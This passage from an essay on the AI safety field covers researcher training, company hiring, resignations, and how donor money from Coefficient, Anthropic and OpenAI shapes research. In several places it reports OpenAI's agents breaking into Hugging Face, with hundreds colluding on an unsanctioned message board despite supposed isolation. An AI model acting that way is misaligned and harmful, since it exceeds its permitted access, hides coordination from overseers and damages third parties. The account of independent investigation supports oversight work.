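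If headcount will soon matter little, long training is a poor use of money. Someone who starts in early 2027 and takes three years to become a mentor would be ready in 2030, two years after OpenAI's target. Funders who expect OpenAI to meet that target should put more money into computing, evaluations and people who can contribute within months. That is a large risk, because if agents stay poor at judgement, the field will have lost years of training that money can't quickly replace. But training everyone as before takes up mentors' time in what may be the most important years.

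Short fellowships in which newcomers direct agents on a mentor's real project make sense under either forecast. Anthropic's fellows did some or all of the setup for both automated experiments, so people early in their careers can already contribute this way. Programs outside the companies can afford this too, since a MATS fellow's computing allowance is about $18,000 over ten weeks, roughly what the nine agents cost.

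## How AI companies compete for the same researchers

Frontier companies badly want people who can choose good projects and find faults in agents' work, and they can outbid almost everyone for them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic advertised its residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, with no background in machine learning required. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a posting for experts in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, a similar annual rate. Much of the fellows' work involves improving Claude's reasoning in their own subjects, so only some of it is alignment research.

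The MATS stipend, by comparison, comes to $60,000 a year. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Fellows and students are mostly early in their careers, so these comparisons exaggerate how much a senior researcher would gain by moving to a company. Companies also pay partly in shares, which can make leaving expensive. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up equity to resign from Anthropic in September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

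The gap in computing power is wider. A MATS fellow gets $8,000 of computing a month, which one of OpenAI's heaviest users among its researchers would use up in about a day. Company staff can also work on unreleased models, which sometimes changes the result. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their best training methods on a commercial-scale Claude model, the improvement almost disappeared. A university team could have developed the method but not run that test. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the best models. Access varies inside the companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

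Researchers who join AI companies give up some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish work about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Both accounts come from people who left OpenAI, and Anthropic or Google DeepMind may be different.

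### What other employers lose

Less than ten years ago, a university could train a leading language model on a handful of chips. By 2025 a frontier model needed more than 100,000 chips and a large team of highly paid engineers. Universities still have plenty of students who want to work on AI safety, and can still do theory and run experiments on small open models, like those Chen and colleagues used. But they play little part in research that requires the newest systems, and a professor who leaves for a company can no longer supervise a group of doctoral students.

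Some researchers who join companies keep training outsiders. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, came from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now a possible mentor for Anthropic's residents. Other programmes lose more when companies reserve their mentors' time for their own. In the earlier model of mentor growth, if company hiring raised the share of mentors who leave each year from 10 to 20 per cent, annual growth would fall from 18.5 to about 12 per cent, and the number of mentors would take six years to double instead of four.

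Government institutes compete for researchers with nonprofits as well as companies. AISI researchers left to help start Resolution in June 2026, and by August it had $160 million in backing from Coefficient. This one case doesn't show how well governments keep their staff in general, but alignment teams in government institutes are small, so a few departures at once can remove much of a team's experience.

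### Who still does alignment research after moving

A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a company's alignment team is still doing alignment research. If they go on to build more capable models, they have left the field, even if their employer describes itself as safety-focused.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists where several of OpenAI's safety leaders went. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved six months later to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. Public career histories like these often don't show how much of a person's work still concerns safety.

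Clay found about 30 fellowship alumni in other jobs at frontier companies. They were only 4.5 per cent of the total, but that total includes people who never joined a frontier company. If 150 alumni had joined one, for example, those 30 would be a fifth of them. LinkedIn profiles also don't show when someone on a safety team spends most of the week improving a product.

### Whether safety-minded researchers should work there

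Supporters of working at the companies argue that someone has to study the most capable models before release, and that only insiders can influence whether a release goes ahead. They also expect that if the most careful people left, less careful ones would replace them. In *Debate*, an online exchange about whether such jobs are ethical, the speaker who defends them accepts that the companies are risking human extinction. The first exception he allows is for a person with a concrete way to prevent the disaster, and he gives the example of those who made the atom bomb's engineering safer during the Manhattan Project. This condition would exclude a graduate who vaguely hopes to be a good influence, though a researcher who has found a way to detect deception in a new model might meet it.

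In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Rogero (2025) always advises against taking a job at a frontier company. Rogero credits the companies with some landmark alignment research, but thinks they devote far more effort to making models powerful and will use safety research for that too if they can. For instance, training on people's ratings made chatbots marketable, and engineers can use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for improving their models. Rogero also argues that safety work gives companies an excuse to keep building larger models.

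Rogero is equally doubtful that joining a company gives someone influence over it. A newcomer has little say, and safety-minded employees lose their standing if they object too often. Someone who joins to raise the alarm may find that only senior staff see the crucial evidence. That person would probably get only one chance to raise it, and the danger may never be obvious to outsiders.

How much safety staff speed up development depends on what they do. A company would pay for work that makes a chatbot follow instructions even if nobody called it safety, so an alignment researcher who does that work may make little difference. A test that finds a model hiding its aims has less commercial use and could stop a release. Rogero's point about seniority is a much stronger argument against taking a first job at a company than against continuing to run a team there.

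The evidence on how much influence safety staff have at OpenAI is mixed. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, in May 2024, and both of the team's leaders left that month. But in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Safety staff can evidently help stop a release when management is willing to listen. Their position may still have weakened, because OpenAI's head of safety left in 2026 and the company placed safety under its research division. OpenAI argued that this would give safety staff a say in a model from the start, while critics quoted by The Next Web thought it would give them less power to delay a product.

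Safety teams may also help a company recruit people who don't work on safety. In May 2024, Fortune suggested that engineers might think twice about joining companies they considered reckless, and named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. If so, an excellent alignment team helps its employer hire the people who build more powerful models, even if none of the team's own research makes models more powerful. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the same engineers also care about pay, colleagues and interesting work.

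### The resignations of autumn 2026

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned on September 8. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and not on safety. According to Axios, Coxon finally decided to leave because models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing.

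Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed with much of this and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger and Coxon therefore disagreed more about where a worried person should work than about the danger.

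Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, the nonprofit that tests models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that governments won't restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what happens inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Benton hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

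David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay on October 3. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, then finding and fixing their problems. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as the models improve (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and he wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), which doesn't address whether a company should release models before fixing them.

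Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that they sometimes put shipping the next model ahead of it. He also rejects the argument that each company must get there before its rivals or China. Bengio admits he played down such warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he asks company staff to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort.

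Bengio has a stake in the outcome because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so he could at least point to a well-funded alternative.

Many of those who stayed also want the companies to slow down. The July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development had 1,134 signatures from company employees, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved the day it appeared (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared for their jobs, which would limit what they could achieve from inside. But the letter probably got more attention because it came from people building the technology than it would have if outsiders had written it.

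Leaving a company does the most good when it leads to useful work elsewhere. Losing one easily replaced safety researcher has little effect on a company's safety work or on how fast it develops models. Senior researchers are harder to replace, so their next job matters more. This makes Benton's move to METR easier to defend than leaving the field would have been. Coxon's case is different because losing a pretraining researcher reduces a company's ability to build stronger models. Many departures at once might force a company to change course, or might just leave it with fewer people who notice faults. OpenAI kept releasing models after the exits in 2024, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

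It isn't clear whether the publicity brought more applicants to safety jobs. Applications were already rising quickly, with those to MATS growing almost fivefold in the three years before Coxon resigned, so a larger number this autumn could be part of that trend. Employers could learn more by asking applicants what prompted them to apply, and by comparing applications in the weeks before and after September 8 for jobs that were open throughout. More applicants would do little for a field that lacks senior people unless some of them were already senior.

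### What could help other employers compete

Nonprofits could keep more researchers by matching company pay, but this costs a lot for each person kept. Suppose a nonprofit pays 20 researchers $250,000 each and raises everyone to $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's range for residents. This costs $3.5 million a year. If it keeps two people who would otherwise have left, the nonprofit has paid $1.75 million for each. The field gains less than the nonprofit does, because those two might have done good alignment research at a company. Benton and Coxon show that some people will leave a frontier company for reasons other than money. Nonprofits therefore don't need to match company pay, but they do need to pay enough that researchers with families can afford to join.

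Funders can buy computing power more easily than they can outbid AI companies on salaries. Shared computing would let several small groups use the same chips and engineers, and it would help most with experiments on open models. Outsiders would still need an agreement with the company that owns an unreleased model to get access to it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough information can investigate an incident at a frontier company. It is weaker evidence that access would keep researchers from taking company jobs, because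 an investigation after an incident is much narrower than daily use of the newest models.

Temporary placements offer that kind of daily use. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company, and Anthropic says it wants its residents to continue in AI research "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". But such schemes also help companies recruit, as Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers has done. A secondment, in which a university or government institute lends someone to a company and keeps their job open, gives the researcher a reason to return. The lender could also ask for the right to publish and some continued access to the company's models, so that the researcher can carry on the work after returning.

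## How the source of the money affects what gets studied

Researchers outside the companies need donors, and many rely on the same one. Todd estimated in January 2025 that Good Ventures, giving through what is now Coefficient Giving, provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and about 80 per cent of many organisations' budgets. Coefficient's giving has grown quickly since then, so its share may have risen.

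A funder of this size can steer a field without telling anyone what to study. Someone with three research ideas and a few months' savings will write up the one most likely to win a grant, so the funder never sees the other two. Groups whose proposals fail have to shrink. If a group of ten loses a funder that provided 80 per cent of its budget, the remaining money pays for two people. The other eight look for jobs where there is funding, usually on topics the funder likes. A few years later, few experienced people are left to write good proposals on the abandoned topic, so the refusal looks right even if it was a mistake.

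Having several funders helps only if they think differently. If five funders each have a 30 per cent chance of approving an unusual idea and they judge it separately, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is only 30 per cent.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

By early 2025, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups tied to the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk who gather around the website LessWrong. These groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Good Ventures had also stopped funding many think tanks outside the United States, which were wary of seeming to be influenced by an American donor.

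Some of these decisions may have been right. A large foundation has to consider its reputation, because one controversial grant can make its other work harder. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that Good Ventures is among the most flexible of the AI funders they advise, and that they helped some of the groups it stopped funding find money elsewhere. But those other donors can't replace Good Ventures, because, according to Open Philanthropy, each gives far less to AI safety and is typically interested in only a narrow part of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

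Under American law, a private foundation such as Good Ventures also can't pay for election campaigns, and it faces a heavy tax on any grant earmarked for lobbying (trying to influence particular laws). It can fund policy research and give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Groups that exist mainly to lobby therefore rely mostly on individuals, who can give as much as they like but get no tax deduction.

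Coefficient Giving concentrates on the worst risks from advanced AI. Its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* explains that philanthropy does the most good where markets fail, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety. This is a good argument for funding alignment research, but it doesn't show which kinds to fund.

In a call for more donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of the money, said that others could correct its blind spots, and recalled cases where it wished other funders had made different bets. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, but the estimate is plausible because good projects may lack money when the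 main funder can't support them for legal or reputational reasons.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from one source, so money from outside donors can let them accept more from Good Ventures. If a grantee will take at most a share *s* of its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from elsewhere lets it accept *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars more. With a limit of one half, that is one more dollar, and a grantee at the limit loses two dollars in total for each dollar an outside donor withdraws.

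### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the new donors are likely to come from the AI companies. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The table gives the value of its charitable commitments at that price. The two employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, converted from $95 a share.

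| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their equity | $112 billion | Mostly late 2027, if they keep the pledge |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | About $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

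The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They can also give away most of their wealth without losing their power over the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each founder helps control it as long as they keep at least 2 per cent of their original holding. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

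The Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half, and TechCrunch reported that the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. Much of this will go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

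The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26 per cent of the company. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued this stake at about $220 billion, based on a company worth $850 billion. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, by the Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026), valued it at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion.

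Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add about $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Ransohoff assumed that donors would spend 10 per cent a year of $370 billion, made up of $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders (80 per cent of a 13 per cent stake in a company then worth $900 billion) and $60 billion from Anthropic's employees. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 per cent, the total would be over $100 billion a year.

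Using the listing price for the Anthropic figures and adding the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May, raises the assets to about $470 billion and yearly giving to $47 billion. But that assumes a 10 per cent payout, which may be too high. American foundations must pay out only 5 per cent a year, and Arcot (2026) cites research finding that 17 of the 40 largest averaged less than that over five years. With a 5 per cent payout and Olson's value for the OpenAI stake, yearly giving falls to about $19 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10 per cent as reasonable but warns that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single estimate suggests.

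These figures cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Neither the founders' pledge nor the Public Benefit Fund reserves anything for alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and says the company's safety research will stay in-house. Anthropic's separate commitments include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for placing early-career workers at nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

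In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The money is for health research, jobs, children's mental health and "AI resilience", according to Klein (2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). Some resilience grants may pay for alignment research, but the pledge sets no amount for it.

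Even a small share of this money could transform the field. Three per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient planned to spend on AI safety in 2026. These donors' preferences therefore matter to the field even if most of their money goes elsewhere.

### What company money did to medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on how a funder's interests affect research. In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry's influence on what health researchers investigate. Industry funding tended to favour questions about products and treatments that companies could sell. Some of the studies used companies' internal documents, which showed firms deliberately funding topics that supported their position in legal and political disputes.

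Money can affect the conclusions as well. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, so checking whether each paper is sound isn't enough to detect this kind of bias.

The comparison with medical research fits some alignment funders better than others. An AI company that pays someone to test its model resembles a drug company that sponsors a trial of its own drug. Good Ventures, whose money came from Facebook, doesn't sell the models its grantees study. Anthropic's employees are in between, because they would be giving away shares whose price may depend on what safety researchers find. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect some effect on the choice of topics,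 but it can't show how large that effect would be.

### Technical research or limits on AI companies

Donors from AI companies may prefer technical research to advocacy for restrictions on those companies. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and its donation match makes charity more attractive than political giving. One employee has publicly wondered whether pledging half their equity to charities was a mistake, because political giving might have done more good.

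The donors also seem to favor safety work that doesn't slow AI companies down. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him arguing for ways to help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Transformer expects groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or write practical policy to receive much more than groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

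In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, and by March its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians who back AI regulation. These donations are good evidence that the donors will pay for some regulation, but weak evidence that they would pay for a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

A preference for technical work might benefit alignment research by bringing in more money, but donors may favour the part that also helps sell AI. Anthropic says it keeps safety research in the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. That reason applies much more to methods for making a model follow instructions than to a proof that a popular training method will fail on more capable systems. Companies will probably fund the first kind anyway, so outside donors would add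 more by funding the second.

### Whether critics can get funding

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation alone doesn't establish that motive, and there are other possible explanations. PauseAI US campaigns for new laws, and a private foundation can fund that work only within limits. Or Coefficient may doubt that the group's protests work.

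Coefficient has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, though the Associated Press reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed if the shares will eventually pay for causes they care about. Employees who have pledged their shares are in the same position. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that the organisation is close to one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

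Critics of Anthropic could receive less money even if every donor is sincere. People who join Anthropic mostly believe that careful companies should build advanced AI, because less careful ones will build it otherwise. To someone with that view, a group that wants to shut Anthropic down looks mistaken, and refusing to fund it is an ordinary judgement about effectiveness. Thousands of employees could each make that judgement without any pressure from the company. Some employees will disagree and fund critics, but critics will probably still receive less than the groups most employees agree with.

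Redwood Research is the best recent test of whether a group that depends on philanthropy can examine a frontier company. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Their published findings embarrassed OpenAI. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. So a large donor made possible scrutiny that no government or company was providing.

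The case is weaker evidence of independence from Coefficient and its future donors. Redwood was investigating OpenAI, which is Anthropic's rival and doesn't pay Redwood's main funder. It would be much stronger evidence if a group that depended on Anthropic's employees for its next grant published a finding that badly damaged Anthropic. OpenAI also invited the investigators, and a company can decline to invite them again. Coefficient has since granted Redwood over $70 million more, which lets Redwood do more work but could make it harder for Redwood to survive a disagreement with its funder.

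Outsiders will have better evidence once employees can sell their shares. They could compare how quickly funding grows at groups that call for binding limits on AI companies and at other safety groups of similar size and age. Slower growth at the groups calling for limits would support Elmore's suspicion, although some might have grown slowly because they were badly run. Funders could help by publishing their reasons for rejecting large grant requests, with the applicant's consent.

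### What happens when AI shares fall

TNW argues that the budget for scrutinising AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies, so it would shrink just when scrutiny mattered more. These sums can change quickly with share prices. TechCrunch's estimate of Anthropic's commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, was $156 billion on the day trading began. At the closing price two trading days later, the same shares were worth $144 billion.

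So far the field has relied mostly on a Facebook fortune, and Facebook's parent company lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022. In its review of the period, Open Philanthropy (2024) says a "chaotic macro environment" led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI. Its giving to AI safety then grew several times over. A funder whose wealth falls can evidently still protect a field it cares about more than others. Hundreds of separate donors at AI companies may not all do the same.

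The damage would also depend on why the shares fell. If a serious accident caused the fall, the field would lose money when governments and the public most wanted independent experts. If investors had concluded that AI was improving more slowly than they expected, researchers would have less money but more time. Some people would still lose their jobs in the second case, but it would be less dangerous.

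Donors can reduce the risk by selling early. Someone with $1 billion of Anthropic shares can give $100 million a year for about ten years, but for only about five if the shares halve in value before they sell any. Moving the money into safer investments protects their plan from a crash at Anthropic. Restrictions on sales prevent most employees from doing this until spring 2027, so nonprofits should avoid relying on pledged money to hire before then. A crash would be less damaging than the collapse of FTX, because charities wouldn't have to return money that donors had earned legitimately.

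### Making researchers less dependent on their donors

The simplest way to spread funding decisions is to fund several regrantors. This works best if donors choose regrantors who disagree with them and with each other, as the example of the five funders suggests. A regrantor whose budget is renewed every year has much the same reason to please the donor as any grantee, so a fixed budget for three to five years would give the regrantor more freedom. Regrantors are hard to find while the field is short of people who can assess projects.

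An endowment gives researchers even more independence, because they never need to ask for money again. But an organisation that spends $10 million a year needs an endowment of about $200 million to live on 5 per cent of it a year. Funders who expect very powerful AI within a few years won't want to lock up that much money for one group. A five-year grant of $50 million would give the same independence during the period they care about most, for a quarter of the money. In both cases the funder can't stop paying if the work is poor, so these grants suit organisations with a long record. Holding an endowment in an AI company's shares would undermine the researchers' independence, because their funding would depend on the company's success.

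Some organisations that examine AI companies refuse money from them. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it told Transformer that its limits are usually tighter. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 Transformer found no published rules from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on donations from frontier companies' staff. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, and its publisher refuses donations from frontier companies' staff.

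Strict rules exclude the strictest groups from the largest new source of money. If less careful evaluators accept that money, they could outgrow METR. Coefficient and other funders without a stake in the companies could prevent this by giving priority to groups that turn such donations down. A compulsory fee on AI companies, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would be even more reliable, since no company could withhold its share after a bad report. But it would need a new law, and the public body would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

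Employees who want to fund advocacy don't have to wait for any of this, because they can give to lobbying groups directly once they are free to sell their shares. These gifts get neither the tax deduction nor the company's match. For a long-serving employee, the match turns each share pledged to charity into four shares' worth of money, so political giving would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, even before counting the tax deduction.

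## How plentiful money changes motives and trust

More money can change who joins a research field and how honest its members are with each other, even if donors let researchers choose their topics. It could do this in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible change | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The field attracts people who mainly want pay or status | When funding falls, recent recruits leave faster than earlier ones |
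| People already in the field lose some of their own motivation | Researchers do less unpaid work, such as reviewing papers, than before their pay rose |
| Disagreeing with funders becomes costly | Grantees criticise funders more in anonymous surveys, or after their grants end, than under their own names |
| Outsiders become suspicious | Good candidates give the field's spending as a reason to stay away |

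Hardly anyone has collected evidence on how plentiful money changes motives and trust in AI safety. The best-documented case is a dispute within effective altruism in the spring of 2022, when the movement was receiving large amounts of FTX money.

### The 2022 dispute over spending

Nathan Young lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), Young wrote that it felt surreal to consider applying for a salary five times that amount.

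That April, George Rosenfeld argued that spending so freely caused two problems. First, it looked bad. People, including some committed members, kept asking whether transatlantic flights and weekends away for privileged students were the best use of charitable money. Second, it could distort people's judgement. If a movement pays a first-year student to run a group and flies them to conferences, the student has little reason to examine its ideas closely. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who doubted the case for prioritising the long-term future but went where the funding was anyway. He still thought most of the spending was worthwhile.

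Rosenfeld's evidence came mainly from conversations, and some commenters had experienced the opposite. One had taken the movement's earlier reluctance to spend as a sign that members weren't serious. A recruiter said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay better far more often than they asked why it paid so much. Organisers at Harvard asked people at a free retreat to rate, from 1 to 10, how uncomfortable the spending made them. The 18 answers averaged 3.1, though anyone who strongly disliked the spending had probably not come.

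In *The vultures are circling* (2022), the pseudonymous CitizenTen warned that people were pretending to care about a cause to win grants. Some were boasting online that it had worked, and CitizenTen had heard of chat groups for gaming applications. The Atlas Fellowship's offer of $50,000 with no conditions gave people an obvious reason to try. When a reader asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote and that the problem was not yet common. CitizenTen also opposed responding by taking fewer risks, testing applicants' loyalty to the movement's views or funding fewer young people.

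Ben Kuhn argued in May that impostors could do much more damage to effective altruism than just wasting the money they took. Wasting half of all grants would only halve what the movement achieved, he reasoned, but people who want money and power also compete harder for promotion and hide bad news from those above them, so honest people leave and the problem grows. Kuhn based this on large companies. His only evidence from effective altruism was second-hand remarks and one grantee who admitted that their project barely fitted the donor's aims. One reader replied that impostors would have to show results to keep their funding. Another reader, asked to name an AI safety organisation that had found it harder to get money because of poor results, named one and said there were others that weren't public.

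William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, shared many of these worries but thought spending too little was the more likely failure. People notice a wasteful retreat, but they don't blame anyone for failing to start an organisation. He calculated that a retreat costing $200 per person pays for itself if it gives each attendee more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of later donating $100 million. He added that grants were harder to get than people believed, since the FTX Future Fund had rejected over 95 per cent of applications in a recent open call.

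The retreat calculation could justify almost any spending on recruitment, because nobody can measure such a small chance. It also leaves out the people a lavish retreat puts off. MacAskill thought recent successes showed that the real chance was much higher, and estimated that the movement had raised over $30 billion by spending about $200 million. But much of the $30 billion was evidently Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, then valued at $24 billion, which vanished in November. MacAskill had thought the return looked very good even without that fortune.

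A commenter on MacAskill's post worried more about deception, and thought that within five years it could be somebody's full-time job to work out how to get money or status from the movement's leaders. Academics in competitive fields had told the commenter that 25 to 75 per cent of their lunchtime conversation was about impressing hiring and grant committees. If that is typical, plentiful money might make effective altruism more like an ordinary university department, with less trust but without the collapse Kuhn feared.

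FTX's bankruptcy ended the dispute before anyone had tested these claims, but it also provided a rough test of them. People who joined for easy money should have left when it ran out, yet most people seem to have stayed. But nobody tracked the newcomers separately, and some may have stayed because they had already given up other careers.

### Whether payment weakens people's own motivation

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether paying people to do something they enjoy makes them less keen to do it. In a typical experiment, researchers promise some participants a reward for working on an interesting puzzle and offer others nothing. They then withdraw the reward, leave everyone alone and measure how long each person keeps working on the puzzle by choice.

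*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and found that most promised rewards reduced the effort people freely chose to make. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) found similar results across 142 experiments.

| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice effort, in standard deviations |
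|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.42 |
| For completing it | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Not tied to the task | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Praise | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.42 means about two-thirds of the unrewarded group carried on longer than the average rewarded person. Participants' self-reported interest in the task changed much less.

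A salary is most like a reward that isn't tied to a particular task. In Lehtivuori's separate analysis of 42 workplace samples, people with higher base salaries were slightly more motivated by the work itself, with a correlation of 0.19. Performance pay had no clear link with motivation on average, and a weak negative one (−0.10) where employees felt controlled by it. These are only correlations, so it may be that motivated people earn more.

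The evidence on performance is more favourable to incentives, though researchers disagree about whether they help with interesting tasks. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) found that individual incentives raised performance by 0.32 standard deviations across 116 studies. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* cites a 2010 review in which incentives hurt performance on interesting tasks. *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?* (Kim, Gerhart and Fang, 2022) cites a 1998 review that found gains even on those tasks. A bonus could also make someone work harder while it lasts but care less about the work once it ends.

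*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) found strong evidence that incentives harm motivation for simple tasks that people were already keen to do. Economists have also found harm in a wider range of activities where the two sides' interests conflict. Alignment research is not simple, but a grantee who needs a renewal and a funder who needs honest results have conflicting interests. A good salary is therefore unlikely to weaken researchers' motivation, but bonuses for each paper, or renewals that depend on impressive results, are riskier.

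### Whether higher pay attracts the wrong people

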